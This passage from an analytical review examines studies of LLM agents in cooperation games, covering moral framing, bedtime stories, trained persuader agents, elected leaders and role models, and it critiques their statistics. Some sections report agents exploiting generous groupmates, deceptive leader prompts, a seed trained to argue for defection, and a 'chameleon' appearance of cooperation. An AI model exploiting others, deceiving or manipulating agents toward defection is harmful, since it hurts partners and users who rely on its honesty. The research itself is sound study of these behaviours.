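The results also depend on the opponent. When GPT-4o played the prisoner's dilemma without the survival condition, it kept the contract in every round with an honest partner but in only 7% of rounds with a dishonest one. The pattern reversed in the privacy setting, where it respected privacy in 40% of rounds if its rival did and in 75% if its rival did not. Respecting privacy loses fewer customers when the rival violates it (8 instead of 22 in the example above), but the losses are the same in the contract setting, so they cannot explain the reversal. Perhaps a partner's dishonesty seems to excuse breaking a contract, whereas users have done nothing to deserve a loss of privacy.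 The pattern is uncertain because each combination had only five runs, and with a privacy-respecting rival, GPT-4o seems to have respected privacy either in every round of a run or in none.

Most models scored highest in the contract setting, although cheating there harms only the partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that agents treat a business partner better than a competitor. Scores may also be higher because an agent can break the contract only by stating a false figure, and developers generally train models not to lie. Even DeepSeek-R1, which almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, reported all its earnings in the public goods version when its partner did too. When its partner reported nothing, it contributed 8% to 10%, about what it would have given by reporting honestly in one month out of twelve.

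Eight of the nine models had lower scores when bankruptcy was possible, while DeepSeek-V3's score hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average in the moral versions of the prisoner's dilemma fell from 58% to 18%, while its public goods average stayed at 74%. Moral wording also made some agents worse at avoiding bankruptcy. In rounds where at least one choice would have bankrupted it, GPT-4o avoided bankruptcy every time in the neutral version but only 54% of the time in the moral settings.

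### Bedtime stories

A story can suggest how to behave without changing the description of the game. *The Power of Stories* (Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with copies of Llama 3.1 70B. Groups of 4, 16 or 32 agents played five rounds of a public goods game with 10 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.5. After each round, the agents learned the group's total contribution and their own payoff.

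Before the game, agents received a story that their mothers had supposedly read to them every night, introduced with the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story". Eight stories, each summarized in about 1,240 characters, were about cooperation. The four controls were two nonsense stories, an instruction to maximize one's own reward, and no instruction at all.

In the main experiment, Großmann and colleagues gave all four agents in a group the same story and ran 100 games per story. Their collaboration score is the contribution rate over all five rounds. In another experiment, they replaced one agent with a free-rider that never contributed, and scored only the other three. In mixed groups, they gave each agent a story drawn at random from the twelve conditions and reported payoffs instead of contributions.

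| Story or control | Same story, contribution rate | With a free-rider, contribution rate of the others | Mixed groups, payoff in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old man and his sons | 96% | 61% | 63.6 |
| Turnip | 95% | 66% | 65.2 |
| Spoons | 91% | 72% | 64.4 |
| Teamwork | 91% | 55% | 67.1 |
| Musketeers | 85% | 58% | 65.5 |
| Peacemaker | 84% | 58% | 66.3 |
| Soup | 77% | 60% | 68.2 |
| Odyssey | 71% | 55% | 68.2 |
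| Nonsense (plumber) | 72% | 60% | 68.4 |
| Nonsense (carrot) | 66% | 60% | 70.7 |
| No instruction | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Maximize own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |

The cooperation stories brought the average contribution rate to 86%, compared with 55% for agents that received no instruction. Not all of this large increase came from the theme of the stories. The two nonsense stories also raised the average, to 69%, an increase almost half as large, and one of them did slightly better than the Odyssey. Großmann and colleagues write that nonsense stories lowered collaboration, but this is true only in comparison with most of the cooperation stories.

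It is unclear why a meaningless story would make an agent more generous. Perhaps the mention of a mother and a bedtime story suggests a kind character, whatever the story is about. The nonsense stories are still the better control for judging the cooperation theme, and the advantage of the cooperation stories over them was 17 points.

That advantage was about the same in groups of 16 and 32, even though a player loses more by giving in a larger group. Each token returns less than 0.05 tokens to its giver with 32 players, compared with 0.375 in a group of four. The average with cooperation stories rose slightly, to 92% with 16 agents and 90% with 32, although a player that cared mainly about its own payoff should have contributed less in the larger groups.

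The advantage of cooperation stories disappeared almost completely when one member never contributed. The other three gave 61% on average with cooperation stories and 60% with nonsense stories. Only the Spoons and Turnip stories still had a clear lead. Agents with the Teamwork story dropped to 55%, from 91% when they played among themselves. Großmann and colleagues note that the ranking of the stories remained broadly similar and conclude that agents adapt to how others behave. Both points are fair, but the near-total loss of the advantage is probably the more important result. Dal Bó and Dal Bó's human players also lost most of their initial increase.

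Großmann and colleagues also caution that the cooperation stories contain many words about teamwork, so an agent might respond to the vocabulary and not to the plot. The stories may also resemble the model's training texts. They were chosen ad hoc and not matched for emotional tone or complexity. The researchers do not regard the results as evidence that language models respond to stories the way people do. In preliminary tests, stories about looking after oneself had much the same effect as the instruction to maximize reward.

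Running each story 100 times makes the score for that story precise, but the general claim that cooperation stories work better than nonsense is based on eight stories and two nonsense texts, all given to one model.

### Who earned most in mixed groups

Großmann and colleagues say that the effect "reverses" when agents in a group are given different stories, because agents prompted toward self-interest then earn more than the others. But the researchers measured how much agents contributed in groups with a shared story and how much they earned in mixed groups, so the claim compares two different outcomes.

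Within any one group, those two rankings have to be opposites. Every player receives the same share of the pool, so

payoff of A − payoff of B = contribution of B − contribution of A

An agent that gives 10 tokens less than another always ends up with 10 more, whatever stories they have read. An agent whose story makes it generous will therefore earn less than the others in its group. The low payoff for the story "The Old Man and His Sons" is a sign that it was still making its holder generous.

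The payoffs also give a rough idea of how much agents contributed in mixed groups. Since the multiplier is 1.5, every token in the pool adds half a token to the group's total payoff. Each agent had 50 tokens to allocate over the five rounds, so

average payoff = 50 + 0.5 × average contribution

When agents in a group had different stories, their average payoff was about 69.4 tokens, assuming each of the twelve conditions occurred equally often. That corresponds to an average contribution of 38.7 out of 50, or 77%, compared with 78% across the twelve kinds of same-story group. So there is no sign that agents with different stories cooperated less overall, although Großmann and colleagues say that collaboration declined.

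The same calculation works for each story, also assuming that an agent's story had little effect on the other three agents. By this estimate, agents with cooperation stories contributed about 88% in mixed groups, nearly the same as among themselves. Agents told to maximize their own reward contributed about 9%, compared with 48% among themselves. They seem to have exploited their more generous groupmates.

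Cooperative agents are still vulnerable, which could matter to anyone who mixes agents from different developers. Agents told to maximize their reward earned about 91 tokens in mixed groups, more than the 75 that each agent would get if everyone contributed everything. Among themselves they would have earned only about 62, since they had few generous players to take advantage of. But this shows only that free-riding is profitable, as it is in every public goods game, so it isn't evidence that stories have the opposite effect when they differ. Groups whose members all had different cooperation stories would be a better test, which Großmann and colleagues leave to later research.

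### The same rules as a community project

Rewriting the rules in friendlier language can affect two models very differently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, each agent first chose to join either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that did not. A member of the first group could spend one token to give another member one token or take away three.

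The standard prompt explained this in technical terms. To check whether the wording mattered, the researchers wrote a second version about a "community project initiative" in which community members made investments. This version called the group with sanctions the Accountable Group and the other the Independent Group. The rules and payoffs stayed the same.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens with the standard prompt and 94.0% with the new one. Free-riding, defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer, fell from 69.3% to 45.7% of decisions with o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the rewording did not change the models' basic behavior, since Llama still cooperated much more than o1-mini.

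That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking of the two models, but the test provides little evidence about the effect of the wording. Llama was already giving nearly everything, so it had almost no room to improve. The drop of nearly 24 points for o1-mini comes from a single run of the new prompt, compared with five runs of the standard prompt. That run includes 105 decisions by seven agents over 15 rounds, but because the agents react to each other, it counts as only one independent observation.

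Other single runs suggest that such a comparison is unreliable. o1-mini's free-riding rose to 90.5% when the researchers raised the multiplier to 2.5, which increases the return on contributing, but it also rose, to 76.2%, when they lowered the multiplier to 1.2. o1-mini may respond strangely to incentives, but it seems more likely that results vary by about 20 points from run to run.

Besides the story, the new prompt included a statement that agents' success depended on how well the group worked together, and an instruction to think about the best approach for themselves and "potentially for the community's overall success". If the drop in free-riding was real, these hints could have caused it. The more attractive name for the group with sanctions apparently made no difference, since o1-mini chose that group 28.0% of the time before the change and 28.6% after.

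The result of such a test also depends heavily on the game. The version of Llama that gave 93.5% here contributed only 24% in MoralSim's neutral public goods game, where half of its opponents never gave anything. Moral wording could therefore raise Llama's contributions far more in MoralSim than in this experiment, where they were already close to the maximum.

### "What if everybody did that?"

Universalization is a way of judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Suppose five people share a lake and can safely catch a total of 50 tons of fish a month. If one takes 20 tons and the others take 5 each, the total is a safe 40 tons. But if all five took 20, they would empty the lake, so by this reasoning it is wrong for even one person to take 20.

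Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested a version of this idea in GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing scenario, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. The agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the fish population collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a shared pasture and factories that pollute a river, use the same mathematics.

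Most models did badly without help, and several emptied the lake in the first month. GPT-4o, the best model tested, kept the resource from running out for all twelve months in 53% of its runs across the three scenarios.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which the program had already calculated. The sentence did not mention right and wrong or include the question of what would happen if everybody did the same. With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Agents collected 29 more units each, and efficiency, meaning their harvest as a share of the largest sustainable one, rose by 24 points. These averages leave out two cases in which the resource had already lasted the full twelve months.

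In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model and setup. The extra sentence made the lake last twelve months instead of one with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, twelve instead of two with Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and nearly seven instead of one with Mistral 7B. The two Llama 2 models still emptied the lake in the first month. With GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the lake lasted twelve months with or without the sentence.

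The effect therefore seems real, at least in models of that generation, but the results suggest that it came from the number in the extra sentence rather than from moral reasoning. GPT-4o had been catching much less than it safely could, and with the extra sentence its efficiency rose from 59% to 97%. A moral appeal to restraint is unlikely to make an agent catch more fish, but information about the safe limit could. GPT-4o-mini went from a total collapse to exactly 100% efficiency in all three runs, as if every agent had taken the permitted amount each month.

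Piatti and colleagues' other tests support the same conclusion. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable amount also kept the resource going for longer. Differences in this skill accounted for about three quarters of the variation in survival time. The extra sentence gave weaker models an answer they could not reliably work out themselves.

Even a completely selfish agent could use that answer, because it loses its own future catch if the lake collapses. GovSim differs here from a public goods game with a known last round, where the selfish choice is to give nothing however well a player understands the rules. The prompt probably changed agents' beliefs about consequences rather than how much they cared about the others, a distinction made earlier for human players.

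van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, compared universalization prompts at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implicit, as expected if newer models can do the calculation themselves. The measured effect of the prompt may therefore not apply to current models. Even *Reproducibility Study*, a rerun of GovSim published in 2026, used small open models such as Phi-4 and compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot show how the strongest models of 2026 would respond.

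### Following instructions and being persuaded

Persuading someone means changing what they believe or want, usually by giving them a reason, an example or a new way of seeing the choice, whereas instructing them may change only what they do. An employee can carry out an order while thinking it is a mistake, and an actor can play a generous character without becoming more generous.

The bedtime story experiment is closer to assigning the agent a role, since the prompt both presents a story and tells the agent that the story influences its behavior. A model that has learned to stay in character would then give more because the prompt describes someone who gives more, even if the story contained no convincing reason to give. Großmann and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that anyone who wants a particular strategy could simply ask for it.

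In MoralSim, the prompt changes the situation. An agent that has signed a contract faces a different decision from one that has not, so behaving differently does not mean it has been persuaded, just as it would not for a person. The GovSim sentence is closer to advice because it gives the agent a relevant fact, but an agent may also treat the number as a quota.

A more basic difficulty is that these agents made no choices before they read the appeal, so there was no earlier decision for it to change. The experiments compare agents that started with different prompts. They can show that the prompts lead to different behavior, but they provide no data for a persuasion count or any other before-and-after measure.

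Simple obedience does not explain all of these results, however. If the agents had treated the cooperation stories as orders to contribute, a free-rider should not have mattered so much. Agents told to maximize their own reward still gave away almost half their tokens when they played among themselves. Qwen3 contributed little in most of the moral settings, although its prompts included the required contribution. The models evidently combine the wording with the payoffs and with what others do. This could still be a flexible way of following instructions, since an agent playing a fair-minded character might well stop giving to a group that contains a free-rider.

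The difference may not matter much to a company that only wants its own agents to cooperate, because it controls their prompts. But it matters to anyone trying to influence someone else's agent, because they usually cannot rewrite its instructions and have to send a message that the agent can ignore. Results from prompts could easily overstate the effect of such a message.

Researchers could separate the two with fairly small changes to these experiments. They could add a control group that receives a plain instruction to contribute, with no story, much like the plain suggestion in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's experiment. They could also remove the sentence about being influenced and present the story as unrelated reading.

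Stories can probably have some effect without explicitly telling a model how to behave. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, found that long negative stories with no explicit instruction to behave badly reduced models' accuracy on moral judgement questions by 12% to 31% on average. However, accuracy on these questions is a different outcome from giving up tokens in a game.

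The most informative change would be to let agents play several rounds before they see the story, then delete it from their prompts and records while the game continues. If they gave more after reading it and kept doing so after it was deleted, obedience would be a much less likely explanation. The other players would have to be programs with fixed behavior, since otherwise the agents might keep giving only because everyone else was still generous.

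## Moral argument and example between agents

An agent that receives a message from another agent usually has other information about the sender, which may include how it votes, what it contributes and how well it is doing. Any of this could change the recipient's behavior without a moral argument.

### Arguing a model out of its first choice

In one of the first tests, in November 2024, Huang and colleagues had a persuader model argue against a target model's first choice in a moral dilemma. They used 100 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, put each one to the target in six equivalent wordings, and kept the conversation in the target's context when it answered again.

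Eight models each took both roles, persuading and being persuaded. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly kept theirs. Models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. The researchers could not say what made a model easy to persuade. The largest models were the hardest to persuade, but the size of Claude 3 Haiku, by far the most easily persuaded, is not public.

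Longer conversations helped the persuader only a little, so after trying 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 turns, the researchers settled on four. With Mistral 7B, the smallest model, longer conversations did not help at all, apparently because the agents drifted out of their roles.

Ambiguity mattered far more. When Llama 3.1 70B tried to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, the change in action likelihood was 0.49 in ambiguous dilemmas but only 0.06 in clear-cut ones. For this comparison, the researchers tested only this pair, which they chose because Llama was a strong persuader and Haiku was easy to persuade. Random variation inflates this measure, but 0.49 is probably too large to be noise alone.

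After the conversations, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B were more willing to choose actions that broke a promise, so successful persuasion did not always lead to better behavior.

These judgments were about hypothetical cases and had no consequences for the models. Later research of this kind has used larger sets of questions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which traces how models change their answers in groups, uses 2,400 questions, of which 800 concern values and moral judgment. Of those 800, 80 are about clear moral norms and 220 are about moral trade-offs.

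### Training one agent to persuade its team

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one "seed" agent to argue for cooperation and placed it among four ordinary agents in a game with points, where its success depended on what the others did. They call the resulting spread of cooperation Alignment Propagation.

The study used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team take turns recommending a choice and giving reasons, then decide by majority vote whether the team plays Black (cooperate) or Red (defect). Both teams gain 3 points if both play Black and lose 3 if both play Red. If only one plays Red, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Points are multiplied by three in round 5, five in round 8 and ten in round 10, so two teams that always cooperate finish with a combined 150 points.

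The researchers produced the seed in four steps:

1. They compared seven models on the game. Kimi-K2 had the highest average combined score, 127, and became the teacher. Qwen3-14B had the lowest, 25, and became the student.
2. They simulated 10,000 games in five settings, such as climate policy and vaccine sharing, against opponents with different fixed strategies. For each round, Kimi-K2 wrote up to three model speeches. Its instructions were to respond to earlier speakers, reason about everybody's welfare, stick to cooperation even after being exploited, and always vote to cooperate.
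3. They kept speeches that gave principled reasons for cooperating and removed those that relied on retaliation or purely on outcomes.
4. They trained Qwen3-14B further on the remaining speeches.

They then tested the seed in three settings that were not in its training: a trade war, a dispute over computer chips, and an abstract version described only with colors and points. Teams of five ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. With one seed in place of an ordinary agent, the rate was 62.2%, and with five seeds it was 95.6%.

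### The seed's own vote

The increase of 37 points overstates how much the seed persuaded others, because the seed also votes. Suppose the ordinary agents vote independently. A team rate of 24.8% then implies that each votes Black about 36% of the time. If one of the five is replaced by an agent that always votes Black, the team needs only two more Black votes from the remaining four:

chance of at least 2 Black votes out of 4 = 1 − 0.64⁴ − 4 × 0.36 × 0.64³ ≈ 0.45

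Cooperation would rise to about 45% even if nobody changed their mind. The real figure is probably lower, because teammates who hear the same discussion tend to vote alike, so a single vote changes the outcome in fewer rounds.

Hsing and colleagues tried to isolate the arguments by muting the seeds, which could then announce only that they were voting Black:

| Measure, teams of five | One seed | Two seeds | Three seeds | Four seeds |
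|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation when seeds argue | 62% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Cooperation when seeds are muted | 38% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Combined score when seeds are muted | −31 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

At face value, one muted seed accounts for about 13 of the 37 points, and its arguments account for the other 24. The researchers conclude that argument drives the effect, but the results for three and four muted seeds make this doubtful. Three seeds are a majority on a team of five, so if they had voted Black as announced, their team would have played Black in every round, but the table shows 50%.

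The seeds may have often voted Red when they could not write out their reasons, or the muted figures may average the two teams. If one team always plays Black and the other always plays Red, the average is exactly 50% and the combined score is 0. An appendix does say that the main experiments used an opponent that always defects. If the muted figures are averages, a team with one muted seed cooperated in about 76% of rounds, and the test would not show that arguments were needed.

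Other results give better evidence that the seed influenced its teammates. With one seed in the team, ordinary agents switched from Red to Black 61 times after the discussion and from Black to Red 28 times. There is no matching count for teams without a seed, so some of these switches might have happened anyway.

Results from larger teams are stronger evidence of persuasion, since one vote in fifteen rarely decides the outcome. In teams of 15, a single seed raised cooperation from 52% to 100% in the trade war and from 60% to 98% in the chip dispute. Each of these figures comes from only five games. Oddly, one seed in a team of five raised cooperation in the trade war only from 32% to 36%. Hsing and colleagues suggest that a speech reaches more listeners in a larger team, and that those it convinces then repeat the argument.

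The researchers also ran a public goods game without a vote and measured only what the ordinary agents gave. Their contribution rate was 58.5% without a seed, 65.8% with one and 73.4% with four. This is probably the cleanest measure of the seed's influence on others. One seed raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, much less than the headline figure.

### Moral reasons and other reasons

It is harder to say whether moral content made the seed persuasive. The filter favored principled reasons, but the sample speech that Hsing and colleagues print is mostly strategic. Its arguments are ones a self-interested team could accept: defecting would destroy trust, the stakes are tenfold in the last round, and steady cooperation makes it easier for the other team to come back.

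The prompt for the abstract version of the game gives the objective as "MAXIMUM TOTAL POINTS" without saying whether the total covers one team or both. A seed that argues for the combined score may therefore only be offering its teammates a different reading of their instructions.

As a control, the researchers trained another Qwen3-14B on general reasoning problems. One such agent in a team of five raised cooperation to 41%, and a full team of them cooperated in 31% of rounds. So the result depended on the content of the training speeches, not only on extra training. But the control speeches contained neither moral nor strategic arguments for cooperating. Training another agent only on arguments about payoffs would have allowed a comparison between moral and strategic arguments.

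The same method worked in the opposite direction. When the researchers trained a seed to argue for defection and placed it among Llama 3.1 8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%, though the seed also had a vote. The ordinary agents evidently followed a speaker that argued persistently and well, whether or not the argument was moral.

### A hundred traders

In the paper's Sugarscape simulation, 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Most are short of one of the two, so they have to trade. Two agents meet, talk and agree on an exchange, but either can then break its promise. Agents with the seed's training completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for ordinary agents, and 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of ordinary agents.

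All 100 agents in one population had the training and none in the other did, and both populations had instructions to exploit their partners. The result shows that the training carried over to a very different game and largely outweighed the hostile instructions. It is not evidence about persuasion, such as whether one agent can influence 99 others, because the trained agents had no untrained partners to persuade.

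Hsing and colleagues did test mixed populations, in which 20%, 40% or 50% of the agents were trained altruists and the rest had neutral instructions. Neutral agents completed about 80% of their trades with altruists. Their trades with each other show whether cooperation spread:

| Share of trained altruists | Successful trades between neutral agents, whole run | The same, ticks 61–80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
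| 0% | 34.8% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 34.5% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 55.3% |

Over the whole run, the altruists made almost no difference to how neutral agents treated each other. They may have had a late effect when half the population was trained, but by then many agents had died, and the survivors may have been the better traders. The researchers attribute the trained agents' success in Sugarscape to reliable behavior rather than to convincing their partners.

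### Elected leaders and what they say

A leader has more influence over a group than an ordinary member with a good argument. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds leaders to GovSim, the fishing simulation described earlier. In the elected version, four of the eight agents are candidates. Each month, every candidate publishes an agenda, the other four agents vote, and the winner's agenda guides the group. All eight then decide privately how much to catch. Only the leader sees the true figures, and the leader then reports on them and opens a discussion. The game lasts at most six months.

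Each candidate's instructions include a social value orientation, a measure of how someone weighs their own payoff against other people's. Altruistic candidates are told to put the group first, prosocial ones to seek good outcomes for everyone, individualistic ones to pursue their own interests, and competitive ones to pursue their own interests and do better than others. Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

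Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and their lake lasted 128.6% longer. The separate results vary much more. "Honest" means the prompt told agents to be truthful, and "deceptive" means it allowed them to mislead.

| Model, group size and prompt | Total catch, no leader → elected leader | Months survived, no leader → elected leader |
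|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 118 → 179 | 1.9 → 4.5 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 118 → 168 | 1.9 → 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 153 → 178 | 3.5 → 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 127 → 133 | 3.4 → 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 114 → 213 | 5.9 → 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 129 → 206 | 5.2 → 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 100 → 161 | 1.0 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 100 → 134 | 1.0 → 3.1 |

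Comparing the plain averages of these eight rows gives smaller gains, 43% in catch and 58% in survival. The much larger reported survival gain may come from averaging percentages, since the 20-agent groups' lake lasted only one month without a leader, which makes any improvement a large percentage. Gemini's lake lasted nearly the full six months with or without a leader. Its groups had been catching less than they safely could, so the leaders helped by increasing the catch.

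Elections also changed who was fishing. Four of the eight agents in each elected group were candidates with their own values, while the groups without leaders contained only neutral agents. In GPT-4o groups with mostly generous candidates, all four candidates caught less on average than the sustainable 6.25 tons a month, so the lake would have lasted longer even if they had persuaded no one.

Groups with a single permanent leader avoid most of this problem, because only one of the eight agents is different. With honest GPT-4o agents, the lake lasted 5.8 months under a permanent prosocial leader and 1.9 months without a leader. The leader's own restraint is too small to explain the difference, so the other seven must have fished less. However, they may have responded to the agenda or to the leader's report on the catch, neither of which has to contain a moral appeal.

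Faulkner and colleagues also had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label what the permanent leaders said in discussions. The cooperative index is the share of a leader's statements in which cooperative reasons outweighed others. "Cooperative" covers moral considerations, but also reputation, emotion, social norms and general arguments for working together, so the index is not a measure of moral language. The judge separately labeled appeals to logic, to emotion and to the speaker's credibility. These are the results for honest GPT-4o agents:

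| Permanent leader | Cooperative index | Logic | Emotion | Credibility | Leader's monthly catch, tons | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Altruistic | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Individualistic | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Competitive | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 34.7 | 1.1 |

The labels seem fairly consistent, since other models largely agreed with the judge on 880 statements. Leaders who used more cooperative and emotional language also led groups whose lake lasted longer. But the experiment did not vary the language on its own. The same instruction about values shaped both what leaders said and how much they caught, so the language may not have caused the lake to last longer.

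Two comparisons suggest that leaders' catches mattered more than their words. Individualistic and competitive leaders talked in similar ways, but the lake lasted about three times as long under the individualistic ones, who caught about a quarter as much. When the prompt allowed deception, prosocial leaders' emotional appeals fell from 0.20 to 0.08, but their lake lasted almost as long as before (5.2 months). Giving leaders with identical catches different speeches would directly test the effect of language.

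### Example without argument

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran ten-player public goods games with zero, one or two "anchoring agents", programs that always contributed everything. The other players were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Contributions were tripled and shared equally, so each token returned 0.3 to its giver. Players saw either everyone's contributions or only the average. In half of the games they knew there would be ten rounds, and in the other half they were told the game would go on indefinitely.

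In the statistical model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the baseline, contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points a round without an anchor, fell by about 0.2 points with one anchor, and rose by about 1.2 points with two. Showing everyone's contributions slowed the decline about as much as adding one anchor. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions.

So example alone can sustain cooperation while the game lasts. To find out why, Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution. With two anchors in the group, agents underestimated the others' contributions by 5 points more than without anchors, and their own contributions fell a further 4.1 points below their predictions. The researchers see this as free-riding on the anchors' generosity.

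That interpretation may be too harsh, because the average that agents were predicting includes the anchors. If two anchors give 100% and seven other agents give 50%, the average is 61%, and an agent that also gives 50% is 11 points below it. The gap could therefore appear without any agent becoming less willing to cooperate.

An example may also persuade because the person setting it is doing well. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a tribe in which seven followers lived for 30 days with Elder Yuri, a cooperative role model. Agents could gather or share food, form alliances, overexploit resources or rob each other. Every evening they read a report of the day's events, rated Yuri and revised their own values, a process the researchers call Moral Mirroring.

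They combined four of those values into a score:

value score = alliances + sharing − exploitation − robbery

The score runs from −4 to +4. Among followers with selfish instructions, it rose from −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| Condition | Selfish followers, days 1–5 | Selfish followers, days 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri cooperates and succeeds | −0.16 | 0.88 |
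| Yuri's cooperation fails | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Yuri succeeds through powers others lack | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| No evening reflection on Yuri | −0.61 | −0.06 |

Selfish followers hardly changed when Yuri's cooperation failed, so they were probably responding to evidence that cooperation works. Followers with more cooperative instructions still improved in that condition, from −0.62 to 0.73, which suggests that Yuri's success mattered less to them. His success in the main experiment was partly due to the setup, since he started with 396 health points and the followers with 24.

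The score is also a doubtful measure of cooperation. Agents write down the numbers themselves after a prompt to reconsider their values, and their actions did not always match. Exploitation and robbery fell by about 65% across the tribe, but selfish followers shared almost no food throughout. The prompt for choosing an action also describes exploitation and robbery as "morally questionable", so the followers received moral guidance that did not come from Yuri.

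### Whether cooperation survives in a new setting

An agent that cooperates only while a persuader or a good example is present may be complying, or responding sensibly to generous partners. If its values have changed, it should also cooperate with partners who had no part in the first game. A transfer test checks this by removing the source of influence, replacing the partners and measuring a new decision. The comparison group also gets new partners and faces the same decision, but was never exposed to the influence.

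Hu and colleagues ran such a test after round 10. Each agent played a single round with "9 new strangers", no anchors and no record of contributions, and could give up to 10 tokens. It kept only its latest summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with anchors did not give significantly more than those that had not. Contributions varied much more by model. Gemini was still generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

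Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchors produced compliance that depended on the setting. The result counts against a strong lasting effect, but such an effect had little chance to appear in this test. A language model's weights do not change while it plays, so any lasting effect has to be in the text it carries forward, which here was one short summary. An agent could have adopted a rule such as "give what the group needs" and lost it when the researchers cleared its record, whereas a person who moves to a new group keeps their memories. The study also had only 36 games for each number of anchors, divided among three models, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

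The one exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more to strangers if it had played with two anchors while everyone's contributions were visible. The researchers call this a "chameleon" strategy, meaning that the model kept up an appearance of cooperation. But nobody from the old group was watching in the new game, so the extra giving fits at least as well with the model having learned something. It may also be chance, since the analysis tested many combinations of conditions.

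Hsing and colleagues used a weaker test. Once a team was cooperating steadily, they replaced its seeds with ordinary agents and let the game continue. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in teams that lost one seed, and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that lost three. Both final rates are far above the 24.8% in teams that never had a seed, but that baseline comes from the three unseen settings, whereas the removal test included settings used in training. In the vaccine-sharing setting, for example, cooperation barely fell, but ordinary Qwen3-14B agents had scored 138 out of 150 there in the first comparison of models, possibly with a more cooperative prompt.

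The agents also still saw the result of the previous round. A new member who learns that both teams have just cooperated has a reason to keep cooperating, regardless of what the old members now value. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting a new game with agents that have previously played with a seed. That test would be similar to Hu and colleagues', except that the agents would have heard arguments as well as seen an example.

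In another version of the tribe simulation, Liao and colleagues made Yuri selfish on day 15. The selfish followers' value score soon dropped below zero and mostly stayed there, while the cooperative followers' score fell but remained positive. Two weeks of good example had little lasting effect on the selfish followers. However, the followers were reacting to a new bad example as well as the loss of a good one, because Yuri began to exploit and rob, and the whole tribe heard an announcement that he now considered cooperation foolish.

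## People advised by an AI in a repeated group game

Møller and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant could make people more cooperative, with 1,283 participants in 307 games. An assistant that argued for giving raised contributions slightly, mostly at the start of the game, while one that argued for keeping the money lowered them by more and for longer.

### A game where selfish players may want to give

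The experiment used a collective-risk game about a fictional flood. In each of five rounds, each of five players received 10 tokens and could contribute any number of them to prevent the flood. The threshold was 6 tokens per player, or 30 for a full group. If the group reached it, players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost their remaining tokens for that round. A player's expected earnings were therefore

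threshold reached: 10 − own contribution

threshold missed: 0.2 × (10 − own contribution)

Players earned 5 cents for each token they kept, on top of a base payment of $3. Each player keeps 4 tokens if all five give 6 each, but only 2 on average if nobody gives any.

Unlike in an ordinary public goods game, a player who cares only about money sometimes does best by contributing. It depends on what the other four give:

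| Others give in total | Missing tokens | Player keeps after filling the gap | Player expects to keep after giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 22 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 28 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

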